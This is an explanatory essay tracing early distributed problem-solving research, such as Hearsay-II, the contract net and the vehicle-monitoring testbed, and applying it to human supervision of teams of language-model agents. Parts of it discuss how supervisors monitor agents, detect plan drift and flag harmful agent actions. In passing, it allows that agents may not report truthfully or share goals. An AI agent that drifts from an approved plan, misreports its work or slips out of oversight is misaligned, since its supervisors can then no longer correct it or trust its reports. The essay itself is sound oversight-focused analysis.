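# What early distributed problem-solving research teaches about overseeing many cooperating AI agents

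## Distributed problem solving and the supervisor's task

In distributed problem solving, several programs together solve a problem that none of them has all the information or ability to solve alone. Research on it began in the United States in the late 1970s under the name distributed artificial intelligence, and later broadened into the field of multi-agent systems. The programs are agents in that each chooses its own actions towards a goal. Early authors often called them "nodes" because each sat at one point of a computer network.

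In the 1980s, an agent was a hand-built program for a narrow job, such as interpreting sensor readings. In 2026, the word usually means a language-model agent, in which a large language model makes the decisions and can use tools. Such agents now work in teams on software and research, and one person, the supervisor, may have to answer for everything a team does. The supervisor faces a problem that early researchers studied from the programs' side, which is how several partly independent programs can keep to one plan when none has complete information.

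### Where the idea came from

In a history of their laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Lesser and Corkill trace the work to a 1976 meeting at Carnegie Mellon University. Robert Kahn of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) suggested combining cheap microprocessors with packet radio, then a new way for computers to exchange data without wires. Processors scattered over a landscape could jointly interpret their sensor data, though the radio links between them would carry little. Victor Lesser had worked on Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that had to resolve errors among many uncertain hypotheses. He wondered whether the same methods would cope with the uncertainty that arises when machines can share only a fraction of their data. He and Lee Erman presented the resulting system, Distributed Hearsay-II, in 1979.

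Much of the interest in limiting communication came from the hardware of the time. Chong and Kumar (2003), in *Sensor Networks*, recall that the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, then had about 200 hosts, and that modems ran at 300 to 9,600 baud. For DARPA's sensor programme, the MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a system that tracked low-flying aircraft by sound. Each of its acoustic arrays had nine microphones, and a mobile station took up a vehicle with its own quiet generator. Military planners had many similar problems. Nilsson (1981), in *Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, examined several in which the computation had to take place at scattered sites, and cited restrictions on communication as one reason to link the machines only loosely.

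The other early test problem was air traffic, studied at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. *Distributed Intelligence for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, Cammarata and colleagues, 1981) described a scheme for civilian air traffic in which a separate processor controlled each aircraft. Each processor sensed or inferred what other aircraft intended, planned for its own, and exchanged messages with the rest.

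Durfee (1999), in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, acknowledges that one large computer could in principle have handled vehicle tracking, but sending it all the raw data would have required a tremendous amount of communication. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, add that if one machine directs all the others, their requests for decisions eventually arrive faster than it can answer them, and if it fails, everything stops. They therefore wanted decentralised control, but acknowledged that organised behaviour is hard to guarantee when no part of the system has an overview.

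Some of this case rests on the equipment of 1981, when computing was fast and sending data was slow. But Durfee, Lesser and Corkill (1989), in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, point out that communication also takes work at both ends, because a program must package what it sends and process what it receives. Faster links do not remove that work. A human reader must also process what arrives, which is one reason a supervisor cannot ask every agent to report everything.

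### Sharing the problem as well as the data

In distributed problem solving, a system has a single job, and dividing up that job is part of its work. Davis and Smith contrast this with distributed processing, where a company might link three machines that handle payroll, order entry and process control. Those machines run in parallel and share resources, but they have separate jobs.

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, shows how much easier a problem becomes when its parts are independent. If each position allows *b* moves and the solution takes *n* moves, a blind search may have to examine about *bⁿ* sequences. Durfee breaks the puzzle into pieces of a fixed size *k*, gives each piece to its own agent, and has further agents combine the answers in groups of *k*, level by level. There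 are about logₖ *n* levels and each takes constant time, so the total time grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The calculation assumes that there are enough agents for all the pieces and no delay in handing out work. It also assumes that the solution of one piece never disturbs another, which is true of few real problems.

*Distributed Problem Solving for Air Fleet Control* (Steeb, McArthur and colleagues, 1984) describes the difficulty that remains when the pieces do interact. Each agent's solution must be locally acceptable, meaning that it achieves the agent's own task, and it must also fit the actions of other agents whose tasks depend on it. The paper adds that "this global coherence must be achieved by local computation alone". A single program has less trouble here because its knowledge covers its whole task.

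Their example is a pair of aircraft on conflicting courses. Only one should detour, because they may collide if neither does and may create a new conflict if both do. Either detour would be a sound decision on its own, so an observer who checked each aircraft's reasoning separately would find no mistake. Good intentions do not help much. Durfee and Rosenschein (1994), in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, compare such agents to helpful people who fall over each other.

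### Four stations and one vehicle

Lesser's laboratory built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed to study such failures experimentally, and used it for most of its research through the 1980s. The testbed simulated a network of sensing stations. Each station ran a program modelled on Hearsay-II, in which specialised modules post hypotheses to a shared work area, called a blackboard, and revise one another's entries. Each station used signals from its own region to build a local map of vehicle movements, and the network had to combine these maps into one.

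A small network of this kind might have four stations whose regions overlap. A vehicle drives from west to east through the regions of stations A, B and C in turn. B's noisy sensor reports many signals that no vehicle made. The vehicle never enters D's region, so D's working processor is idle.

Suppose each station works alone. A and C soon have clean tracks for their own stretches of road, but B repeats the work they did on the strips they share with it. B also has many candidate tracks, most of them ghosts, and can only work through them one at a time while D waits. When B finally settles on the track that best fits its own readings, that track may meet neither A's nor C's. The three stations would then have acceptable local answers that don't form a map.

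Anyone who can see all four stations at once can spot most of the remedies. A could tell B where and when the vehicle left A's region, which would rule out most of the ghosts. D could take over some of B's readings, and one station could leave a shared strip to its neighbour. Durfee and colleagues list all of these among the aims of cooperation: exchanging predictive information, exchanging tasks and avoiding useless duplication. But they also list the aim of sometimes having two stations interpret the same data, because agreement raises confidence in the result. Whether A and B are wasting effort on their common strip or checking each other therefore depends on what somebody wanted from them, which they can't tell from their sensor readings.

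More communication does not always solve the problem. If B sends its ghost tracks to everyone, A and C may spend their time on vehicles that do not exist. Durfee and Rosenschein describe this hazard in the vehicle-monitoring work, where agents that shared a goal could still flood one another with unnecessary information or draw one another into unimportant tasks.

### The intended plan, and ways of leaving it

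In this example, a supervisor oversees the four stations and can change or stop their work. The supervisor approves an intended plan with goals, a division of work and limits. The goal here is to produce one map of the vehicle's path. A is to cover the west, B the middle and C the east, while D helps B with its backlog. The limits might be that stations send raw readings only to D and that each keeps watching its own region.

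A local plan is what one agent currently means to do. For example, agent B might plan to test its candidate tracks from the strongest signal to the weakest. A local plan is more detailed than the intended plan, and the supervisor may never have seen it.

An agent replans locally when it changes its own plan in response to something new. It often has good reason to, since, as Durfee observes, conditions can change during execution or turn out to differ from what the planners knew. If a central coordinator is slow to reach or often absent, it may be better to let agents change their own plans than to have them refer every change to it. Suppose that B, receiving too much noise, stops monitoring the middle of the road and turns to the strip it shares with C, where the signals are clearer. C finds B at work there and moves further east. D, which was waiting for B's surplus readings, receives none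 and starts to search its own empty region again. Each change is reasonable given what the station knew, but no station is now tracking the vehicle through the middle.

The result is plan drift, a growing gap between what the team is doing and the intended plan. Replanning doesn't always cause drift. If B had only changed the order in which it tested its candidates, it would have replanned without departing from what the supervisor had approved. What counts as drift also depends on how the supervisor worded the plan. If D helps C, it drifts from a plan written as "D helps B", but not necessarily from one written as "D helps whichever station is furthest behind".

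Agents are consistent with one plan if their current actions could all be steps in a single plan that the supervisor approved. They need not have the same picture of the situation, and D need not have any picture of the road at all. In the aircraft example, suppose a supervisor would accept either of two plans: the first aircraft detours while the second holds its course, or the reverse. If both detour, each is carrying out a step of *some* approved plan, so a supervisor who checks the agents one at a time will pass them both, even though no approved plan contains both steps.

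Under this definition, agents' actions can fit together perfectly and still fail the test, as they would if all four stations worked together to track a different vehicle. The test also covers only current actions, so a supervisor can't use it to predict what an agent will do next. B may be doing approved work now while its local plan is to abandon the middle of the road as soon as that work ends. To catch this before it happens, the supervisor has to know something of B's local plan while there is still time to intervene.

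### From coordinating agents to overseeing them

The early researchers asked how agents can coordinate, and they judged a network by its results. On the vehicle-monitoring testbed, according to Durfee and Rosenschein, they looked at how long the agents took to produce a correct map, how much the agents communicated, and how well the network withstood lost messages and failed stations. A supervisor has to ask how a person can know what the agents are doing and correct it. A fast and accurate network may be very hard for a person to follow, and those measurements would not show this.

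The difference comes from what the researchers could assume, having written the agents themselves. Durfee and Rosenschein explain that work in this tradition assumed agents that report truthfully, accept tasks when they can, and act as their builders intended, and that it often assumed one designer whose goals all the agents embodied. Under those assumptions, agents fail to keep to the plan because of partial knowledge, bad timing or broken equipment. Durfee and Rosenschein add that agents with common goals can get in each other's way just as rivals do. This ought to worry a supervisor who can't make the same assumptions, because someone who only watches the agents' behaviour may be unable to tell whether they share goals.

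This limits what the old research can offer, but much of it still applies. Partial knowledge and bad timing cause problems for honest and dishonest agents alike, and a supervisor who cannot keep cooperative agents to a plan has little hope with any others. By 1984, Steeb and colleagues had given up looking for a universal method, having come to believe that no general algorithm determines the best form of cooperation and that a method that works well under one set of conditions fails under another.

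Research in this period produced three approaches to coordination. In the first, an agent called a coordinator divides the work and assigns each piece to a suitable agent. In the second, agents exchange tentative results and correct one another as they go, so one agent's partial track helps another discard false tracks. In the third, agents share their local plans and make commitments to one another to do particular things. A supervisor can inspect a list of assignments in the first approach, a stream of provisional findings in the second, and a set of declared intentions in the third.

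Early papers on distributed problem solving differ on how much time agents should spend coordinating, since every message they exchange to stay coordinated takes time from the problem itself. They also differ on whether messages should pass through one agent, through layers of coordinators, or directly between equals, and on how freely an agent may replan, because one change of plan can force a chain of others. A human supervisor also has to work out how to notice drift before it does damage and how many agents one person can follow. The evidence comes from programs that did what their builders wrote, so it is unclear how much of it applies to agents whose decisions come from a language model.

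## A coordinator divides the work and assigns it

If a single coordinator decides which of two aircraft on conflicting courses should detour, the aircraft cannot end up following different approved plans. The supervisor has only one decision to inspect, and correcting it corrects both aircraft. Davis and Smith preferred decentralised control but conceded that a fully centralised system has advantages. One processor tracks what all the others are doing, so it can make sure that every task gets attention, that processors rarely wait for one another, and that each task goes to a machine able to handle it.

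Early researchers gave coordinators this authority in two forms. In one, a central planner works out how the agents' actions fit together before they act. In the other, the contract net, a manager hands out tasks as they arise and collects the results.

### Merging plans before anyone acts

In central multi-agent planning, one agent collects the plans the others have made for themselves, looks for conflicts, and adds steps to prevent them. Durfee describes a version adapted from Michael Georgeff's 1983 work. Each agent writes its plan as a fixed sequence of actions. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which hold afterwards. It may also have "during" conditions, which hold only while it is under way. For example, a robot passing through a doorway blocks it while passing and leaves it clear afterwards.

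The coordinator compares the actions of different agents in pairs. Two actions can run at the same time if all the conditions of one are compatible with all the conditions of the other. If they aren't, the coordinator checks whether one action could go first and still leave the other's preconditions satisfied. For example, two robots can't go through a doorway together, but either can go first. If neither order works, the actions conflict, and the coordinator has to keep the agents out of any situation in which both actions are due to run.

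Some conflicts are caused by actions taken well before the plans clash. Suppose two delivery robots each need the only key and the only trolley, and return both at the end of the job. Robot 1 plans to take the key first, and robot 2 the trolley. These actions don't interfere with each other, but afterwards neither robot can take its next step. Neither robot could find this problem by examining only its own plan, but the coordinator can find it by working backwards from the blocked steps. A situation is unsafe if every way forward from it is unsafe, so robot 2 must not take the trolley while robot 1 has the key. The coordinator adds a wait to robot 2's plan that lasts until robot 1 signals that it has finished.

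The search can be large because two plans of ten actions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in more than five trillion. Durfee's coordinator first drops every action that doesn't interfere with any other. If team members mostly use their own equipment, this leaves only short sequences to compare.

A coordinator can also write the whole plan itself and then divide it into parts, trying to keep steps that depend on one another with the same agent. But it can't easily tell which agents are available for the parts until it has divided the plan. If agents aren't available for the division that seems best, the coordinator has to divide the work differently or plan again.

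Both versions depend on what Durfee calls "correctness of knowledge and predictability of the world". If robot 1 breaks down while holding the key, robot 2 will wait for a signal that never comes, unless the coordinator is watching and can replan. Sensor networks rarely meet these assumptions, and researchers who worked on such networks found central planning too rigid. Whether stations B and C need to work together depends on where the vehicle goes, and Durfee points out that the relationships between areas vary as much as the vehicles' possible movements. A planner would have to foresee every possible movement or keep rewriting the plan, and each rewrite would need new information from every station.

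### Announcement, bid and award

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way to assign work without a complete plan. An agent with a task to assign becomes its manager, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. These roles are specific to each task, so an agent can be a contractor to one agent and a manager to several others at once.

Davis and Smith illustrate the method with a simulated network that maps traffic over a large region. A "monitor node" has to deliver the finished map. It has the names of the agents that could each take charge of a subarea, but not their positions, so it sends them an announcement that describes the task and requests their positions. In general, an announcement has four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.

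The candidates reply with bids that give their positions. The monitor node uses the positions to split the region into subareas of roughly equal size, chooses some of the bidders, and sends each chosen bidder an award that names its subarea. If the agents had been in other places, the same procedure would have produced a different division without any reprogramming.

Each area contractor then becomes a manager and announces its own work. It looks for agents to assemble related signals into groups, and those agents in turn look for agents with sensors. In Smith's sample messages from this last stage, agent 25 asks for bids from agents in area A that have a sensor. Agent 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors, and agent 25 names two of them in its award. Once the network is running, the sensor agents report signals, the next level up combines them into groups, the area contractors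 build area maps, and the monitor node joins these into one map.

Manager and contractor choose each other, which Davis and Smith call mutual selection. A sensor agent prefers the nearest manager because short-distance communication is more reliable, while a manager wants sensors of different types spread across its area. An idle agent may wait for a better announcement, and a manager may reject every bid and announce the task again later. The manager doesn't need an up-to-date record of everyone's abilities and workload, since the bids supply the relevant information. This removes one of the central planner's difficulties, having to divide the work before knowing who could take it.

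Managers that each make a good choice for their own task may still produce a poor overall assignment. In an example from Davis and Smith, two managers have each received bids from contractors X and Y. The first manager rates X at 0.9 and Y at 0.8, while the second rates X at 0.8 and Y at only 0.2, so both prefer X. Assigning X to the first manager and Y to the second gives a total rating of 1.1, while the reverse gives 1.6. Neither manager can work this out without knowing the other's ratings. Davis and Smith report that such mismatches did little harm in the few experiments they had run.

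### What a contract shows and hides

A contract is useful to a supervisor mainly because it ties a piece of work to two identifiable agents, the one that assigned it and the one that accepted it. The manager can also ask for interim reports, in which case the contractor stops after each partial result and waits for an instruction to continue, so the manager can check the work at each stop. If the manager ends a contract, the contractor must stop work and end all its outstanding subcontracts. A supervisor could therefore cancel the mapping of one subarea without first finding every agent involved in it.

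Smith also considered what happens when no agent bids on a task. The manager can demand immediate replies, and agents then answer that they are busy, are ineligible, or ranked the task low. If all are busy, the manager can wait. If all are ineligible, it may have made the conditions too strict. A supervisor who saw only that the task was unassigned would not know which problem to fix.

But a manager sees only one level down. The monitor node deals with area contractors, and the sensors are two levels below those. If a sensor fails and its manager doesn't replace it, the monitor node may receive an area map that looks complete but is missing a vehicle. Contractors can also communicate directly across the hierarchy. In the traffic example, an agent that classifies vehicles can ask a sensor agent for more data without going through either agent's manager.

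The contract net also has no list of all current contracts. An earlier system for sharing computers registered contracts centrally, but Smith left this out to reduce the number of messages. Davis and Smith presented the contract net as distributed control and stressed that the monitor node was not a central controller. Someone who chose the contract net to have one place to inspect would need to put the register back. Modern equipment could easily handle the extra messages, but somebody would still have to read the register.

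Subtasks that turn out to affect one another are a more serious problem. Smith recommended the protocol for work that divides into fairly independent pieces. When a manager knows of a dependency, it can delay one task until another has progressed far enough, or pass interim results between contractors. Davis and Smith suggest, for example, that an agent near the border of two subareas could report to the area contractors on both sides. But many dependencies appear only during the work. When a vehicle crosses from one subarea into another, the two contracts become dependent, although neither contract includes that dependency. Each contractor might submit a map that is reasonable on its own but disagrees with the other map about where the vehicle crossed. Durfee concludes that contracting can set up a sensor network but is not enough for using one.

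### Lead agents and their workers

Many current teams of language-model agents have a coordinator called a lead agent or orchestrator. Anthropic describes its own team in *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the lead agent analyses the user's question, devises a strategy and launches several specialised workers, which search for information in parallel. Each worker has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and sends a condensed version of its findings to the lead agent.

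On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a team led by its model Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split this into separate searches and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

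This doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a coordinator. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*, single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the usual measure of its running cost.) At those rates, the team would have used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. To separate the effect of organisation from that of using more tokens, one would have to let the single agent use as many tokens as the team.

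How well the design works also depends on the task. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes the design as good for research that splits into parallel strands and less effective for tightly interdependent work such as coding. That judgement concerns models from 2025, but it is close to the advice Smith gave in 1980.

A lead agent has more authority than a manager in the contract net because it creates its workers. There is no bidding stage in which a worker could turn out to be ineligible or decline the task. If the lead writes a poor brief, it may only find out from the results. The workers also return only selected information. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's description of workers condensing "the most important tokens for the lead research agent". The lead can check what a worker includes, but the summary may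 not show that the worker misread or skipped a document. A supervisor who reads only the lead's final answer sees a summary of these summaries.

### Making every delegator answer for its part

In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) propose that any agent that delegates work should remain responsible for managing it. They offer their mechanism, RCM, as an alternative to a central coordinator. Under RCM, each delegating agent takes on a coordinator's duties, but only for the work it delegates.

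When one agent, the delegator, asks another for a result, RCM creates a record of the commitment. The record states the result wanted, when work may begin, how to judge whether it is complete, and what permissions and resources the second agent has. The status is at first "requested", and only the delegator has duties. Once the second agent agrees, it must do the work and report anything that affects it. The delegator must monitor progress, step in when something goes wrong, and check the result against the agreed criterion before closing the record. If the second agent subcontracts part of the work, it takes on a delegator's duties towards the subcontractor and still owes the original result. Rules block actions that don't fit the record, such as starting work on a request that nobody has accepted.

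Nguyen and colleagues tested RCM against ten other systems, including several with designed roles or a central orchestrator. The most relevant test was Claw-Eval, a set of office tasks that span several software services and include deliberately introduced failures. The researchers divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. Using GPT-5.4, RCM scored 72.8 and the next-best system, AgentVerse, scored 66.5. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. RCM with GPT-5.4 tied for first on mathematics problems and came second on coding problems, neither of which required agents to work together.

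The researchers also recorded what happened after a tool or service returned an error. Under RCM, agents reported every such failure and changed course after 99% of them, and 67% of those changes solved or got round the problem. AgentVerse's agents reported about 96% of failures and changed course after about 96%, but only 41% of their changes worked. Under both systems, agents were evidently better at noticing failures than at resolving them.

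To see which parts of the mechanism mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. The score fell from 72.8 to 60.4 without the delegator's explicit duties, and to 50.4 without the duties of the agent doing the work. Another change is directly relevant to top-down authority. RCM normally gives the task to all agents at the start. When the researchers gave it only to the most suitable agent, which then had to involve the others, the score fell to 61.5, below AgentVerse's, so RCM's lead depended partly on briefing every agent.

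A separate experiment tested the delegator's monitoring role on records of agents' actions, some of them harmful. A small Qwen model caught 15% of the harmful records without RCM's procedure and 82% with it. About a third of its alarms were false, which a supervisor would have to allow for.

These results support giving every delegation an owner, but they are weaker evidence about tall hierarchies, because only 3.3% of the classified runs were hierarchical cascades. No agent under RCM sees the whole pattern of commitments. A supervisor could in principle collect the records in one place, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether a person could follow them. They warn that more autonomous coordination may reduce direct human oversight, and recommend keeping audits and human control where stakes are high.

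### Objections to a coordinator

The oldest complaint about a coordinator is that it becomes a bottleneck, and the usual answer is to add a layer. Davis and Smith thought that a region with several thousand area contractors might need another level between them and the monitor node. A busy manager can also pass on some of its coordinating work. In their traffic example, an overloaded area contractor leaves the tracking of each vehicle to a contractor below it, even though the area contractor is in the best position to combine the results. A manager that does this loses some of the overview that was the reason for having a coordinator. Nguyen and colleagues add that a language-model orchestrator's own reasoning ability limits what the team can achieve. Extra layers would not remove that limit if the agent at the top still made the important decisions.

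A coordinator is also a single point of failure. The contract net handles this well at every level except the highest. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again, and most managers are themselves contractors to another manager. Only the supervisor is above the monitor node, so the supervisor needs some way to notice that that node has stopped. Under central planning, agents that already have their parts of the plan can continue without the planner until something unexpected happens.

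The third objection is that the coordinator's information is out of date, which is one reason to let agents change their own plans. Some designs even allow an agent to override its coordinator. Researchers have measured how central and lateral organisation compare. Coordinators can still be defended, because they need not settle every detail. Durfee notes that resolving a conflict at a more abstract level takes less time and fewer messages, at the risk of imposing unnecessary limits. For example, a coordinator might let one delivery robot use a corridor in the morning and another use it in the afternoon. The corridor would often be empty, but the rule would still work despite most delays and changes of order, and a supervisor could check it at a glance. A minute-by-minute timetable would use the corridor better but might fail at the first late delivery.

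Coarse rules help less when agents need one another's findings to do their own work. In the four-station example, the coordinator can assign the middle of the road to B, but B also needs A's track to discard its own ghosts. That track does not exist when the coordinator divides the work, and A may be unsure of it even after producing it.

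## Agents exchange tentative results and correct one another

A can help B sooner by sending its track before it is sure the track is right. A wrong track would mislead B for a while, but B's own readings might expose the mistake, and B could then tell A. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill described this approach in 1981 and called it "functionally accurate, cooperative". A network is functionally accurate if its final answer is acceptable, even though many of the results its agents exchanged were incomplete or wrong. It is cooperative because the agents have to exchange results repeatedly to reach that answer.

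*A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (Lesser, 1991) reports that around 1980, designers of distributed systems normally divided a job so that each agent had all the data for its part and could finish it with almost no contact with the others. Work in a sensor network can rarely be divided this way, and keeping every agent's information complete and current would take too many messages and too much waiting. In response, Lesser and Corkill let agents hold inconsistent views and made removing the inconsistencies part of solving the problem.

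### The blackboard in Hearsay-II

The method came from speech understanding. Erman and Lesser write in *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System* that Carnegie Mellon's first system, Hearsay-I, had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. Its successor, Hearsay-II, had to handle larger vocabularies and looser grammars, so each stretch of sound could be interpreted in more ways.

In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues present the program both as a solution to that problem and as a general framework for making independent processes cooperate. Each process was a specialised module with one kind of knowledge, such as how sounds form words or which words can follow one another. The modules communicated only through the shared blackboard, where they posted hypotheses on levels that ran from sounds up to phrases, each with a rating of how likely it was.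 Any change to the blackboard could trigger a module that could use the new information.

Suppose one module matches a stretch of sound to both "ship" and "chip" and posts both words on the blackboard. A grammar module finds that only "ship" forms a phrase with the words on either side, so "ship" gains support. "Chip" stays on the blackboard with a lower rating, and the program can return to it if it later rejects the phrase. The first module doesn't have to choose the right word, as long as the right word is among its candidates.

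### Two agents and an echo

When several agents each have their own blackboard and their own part of the data, they have to do the same thing by sending messages. In Lesser's example, two agents, A and B, track aircraft by sound in overlapping regions. An aircraft flies through A's region and then B's over ten time steps. A's sensor detects it at steps 1 to 3 but misses it at steps 4 and 5. From step 4 to step 7, A also receives a reflection of the aircraft's sound, which looks like a second aircraft.

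Working alone, A joins its three good readings and the four reflected ones into one long ghost track. B follows the real aircraft from step 5 to step 10 but has too few points to be confident of the track.

B sends A its track. A finds that the track would connect with its own first three readings if its sensor had missed the aircraft in between. A therefore splits its ghost track and assigns those three readings to the aircraft. B's data from the shared strip support treating most of the remaining four readings as a reflection, and the aircraft now explains where the reflection came from.

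Neither agent could have found the full track by adopting the other's finished answer, because A's was wrong and B's covered only part of the flight. The final track also includes a position at step 4 that no sensor recorded, which the agents inferred from the rest. Someone checking the map would want inferred positions marked.

This method requires more of each agent than working alone does. An agent must proceed with incomplete data and reconsider its decisions when more arrives. It must also keep competing interpretations, record the information behind each, and use part of a message even when the rest contradicts its own data. In return, agents can send short summaries instead of raw readings, and they don't have to wait for one another.

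### Three copies of Hearsay-II

Lesser and Lee Erman tested the idea with three agents, each a complete copy of Hearsay-II. Each agent received one continuous segment of a spoken utterance and exchanged only high-level hypotheses, such as candidate phrases, with the others. The segments overlapped enough that every word fell entirely within at least one. The overlap was necessary because the module that checked candidate words couldn't match a word against only part of its sound, but it also made the test easier, since no agent had to identify a word from a fragment.

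The three agents reached the same result as the centralised version while exchanging only a limited amount of information. The system kept working when the researchers made the communication channel unreliable and messages were lost. Each agent used the messages it received in the same way as its own hypotheses and didn't depend on any particular one, so a lost message did not leave it waiting. Under central planning, by contrast, a delivery robot could wait forever for another robot's signal.

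The speed-up was slight for three processors. Corkill and Lesser (1984), in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, describe some of the waste. An agent that had found a good solution for its own stretch could not switch to other work, so it kept producing worse alternatives. An agent with noisy data often quickly reached a wrong answer and sent it to agents with better data, which then spent time on it. Lesser calls this effect distraction. The agents expected nothing from one another, which made the network robust, but Lesser says it also caused the waste because they could not plan around one another.

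Lesser also gives a numerical example of how sensible local choices can waste effort. Each agent rates its possible tasks by importance and does the highest-rated one first. Agent 1 has tasks rated 95 and 90. Agent 2 has finished its highest-rated task and has two left, rated 50 and 40. The result of agent 1's 90-rated task would change those ratings to 40 and 60, reversing their order. But agent 1 does its 95-rated task first, so agent 2 starts on the less important one. To prevent this, agent 1 would have to do its 90-rated task first, but its ratings don't reflect the benefit to agent 2.

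### Roles and areas of interest

Lesser's laboratory developed two remedies together. Agents could request information they needed as well as send results, and each agent had a role. On the vehicle-monitoring testbed, an "interest area" specification defined that role. It set how important each kind of work was for the agent, what the agent should send and to whom, and how much weight it should give to results and requests from each of the others. In the four-station network, B's specification might give priority to the middle of the road and require B to send C any track that approaches the strip they share.

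Corkill and Lesser compare a set of roles to a strategic plan. It contains only decisions that will stay valid for some time, and each agent works out the details. An agent can even depart from its role's preferences, for example when it has poor data for its preferred task and good data for another.

Corkill and Lesser say that such a scheme needs coverage, connectivity and capability to succeed. Coverage means that at least one agent works on each part of the problem. Connectivity means that agents interact in a way that lets them combine their partial results. Capability means that the network has enough computing power and communication for both. A supervisor can check a set of roles against these conditions before work starts, and coverage is worth checking again later. When B abandoned the middle of the road to help C, the network lost coverage even though every station was still busy.

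Fixed roles only partly solved the problem. If two agents could do the same task, the rules lowered its priority for one of them, which reduced duplication but sometimes delayed important results. The rules took no account of which agent was overloaded or had better data at that moment. Corkill and Lesser wanted a network to detect when its structure had stopped working and to redesign it. A supervisor might want to approve such a redesign first, because it would change which agents do which work.

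### Scepticism towards received results

In distributed Hearsay-II, agents were distracted partly because they did not separate how likely a received result was to be correct from how important it was to work on. A confident but wrong phrase from one agent could therefore draw others away from correct phrases of their own. The testbed rated the two separately, so an agent could accept that a neighbour's track was probably right and still finish its own work first.

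In their history of the laboratory, Lesser and Corkill list the benefit of an organisation of "skeptical agents" among the lab's early contributions. A sceptical agent doesn't let a result it receives automatically override its own data and priorities. Without this restraint, agents can all end up working on the same partial result. More and more agents then support one interpretation, though they may have no more evidence for it than the first agent had.

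One way to avoid duplicate work can make this worse. When an agent receives a highly rated result, it can suspend any work that would only reproduce that result. If the sender later lowers its rating of the result, it must tell the receivers, or they will keep neglecting the alternatives. Lesser's group implemented the fullest version of this mechanism only in a single-agent system, so they did not measure its effect on a network.

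An agent can also be too sceptical. If it relies mainly on its own data, it makes little use of the help it receives. In the aircraft example, A would have kept its ghost track. A designer can set the balance between an agent's own data and what others send in advance, for example if one agent's sensor is known to be unreliable. But Lesser found that designers often cannot predict whose information will be better, in which case agents have to adjust the balance as they work.

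### Checking that the team converges

In this approach, disagreement between agents is a normal stage of the work. A supervisor who stopped A and B at their first contradiction would have stopped them just before they resolved it. It is more useful to check whether contradictions are disappearing and whether the emerging result fits all the agents' evidence.

*A First Step Toward the Formal Analysis of Solution Quality* (Carver and Lesser, 1994) uses as its model a system called DRESUN, which offers a practical way to check this. A DRESUN agent records an open question whenever another agent might have evidence about one of its hypotheses. In sensor interpretation, these questions come in only three kinds: whether two agents' interpretations match where their regions overlap, whether a track that leaves one region continues in the next, and whether another agent has evidence that a hypothesis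 requires, such as the source of a reflection. A supervisor could follow the number of open questions without studying every track. However, the questions concern only hypotheses that agents have already formed, so a short list may mean either that the agents have settled their differences or that none of them thought of the right explanation.

Carver and Lesser also prove that, under certain conditions, a network will reach an acceptable solution whenever a single machine with all the data would. They call a solution acceptable if every hypothesis in it has a belief rating above a set threshold. The proof requires each agent to process all its data and construct every possible interpretation of them. The agent must then resolve the open questions about its best solution. If that solution is still not acceptable, the agent must continue with the other questions until it has an acceptable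 one or no questions remain.

Few real systems could meet these conditions. When nobody knows how many vehicles there are or which reading belongs to which vehicle, the number of possible interpretations grows rapidly. Practical systems therefore leave some data unprocessed and some interpretations unexplored. Under less demanding conditions, Carver and Lesser can guarantee only some probability of a comparable solution.

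Even so, networks of this kind produced the correct solution in a high proportion of cases, and later work at the laboratory offered an explanation. In many domains, once an agent is confident enough in its best local hypothesis, given limited information from the other agents, that hypothesis is likely to be part of the correct overall solution. The researchers called this property domain monotonicity. It gives a supervisor some reason to trust a confident agent, but someone has to establish that the property holds for the work in question.

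A team may also fail to converge because its agents all revise their results at once. *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) describes this problem in early research on traffic lights, where each agent adjusted its signals in response to its neighbours while they were adjusting theirs. Performance improved when agents made smaller changes, updated at different rates, or gave priority to changes from certain neighbours. Lesser and Corkill suggest that slower updates give groups of agents time to build consistent pieces of the solution. They knew of no theory that explains in detail how wrong or outdated information affects a whole network, so a supervisor cannot calculate how long a disagreement should last. But two agents that keep reversing their positions on the same point probably need help.

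### Errors that further exchange cannot repair

The case for tolerating temporary errors rests heavily on interpretation tasks, where, as Lesser acknowledges, uncoordinated behaviour only delays a valid interpretation. Lesser and Corkill later observed more broadly that agents can tolerate most wrong coordination decisions without severe harm, but this concerns overall performance, and a good average can hide one disastrous action. An agent can withdraw a mistaken track but can't take back a payment or restore a file that has no copy.

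Agents whose work leads to irreversible actions can still exchange tentative results, as long as they do so before they act. Lesser describes a fire-fighting simulation in which agents planned how to lend one another bulldozers. Whether an agent could lend a bulldozer depended on how flexible its own plan was, so the agents exchanged tentative plans until they found an arrangement that worked for both. They could easily change a plan before a bulldozer left, but sending one to the wrong fire would be hard to undo. Before any such action, a supervisor needs the agents to agree, at least on the results that the action depends on. The supervisor also needs to know which results those are, and can find them using the record of what information each result was based on.

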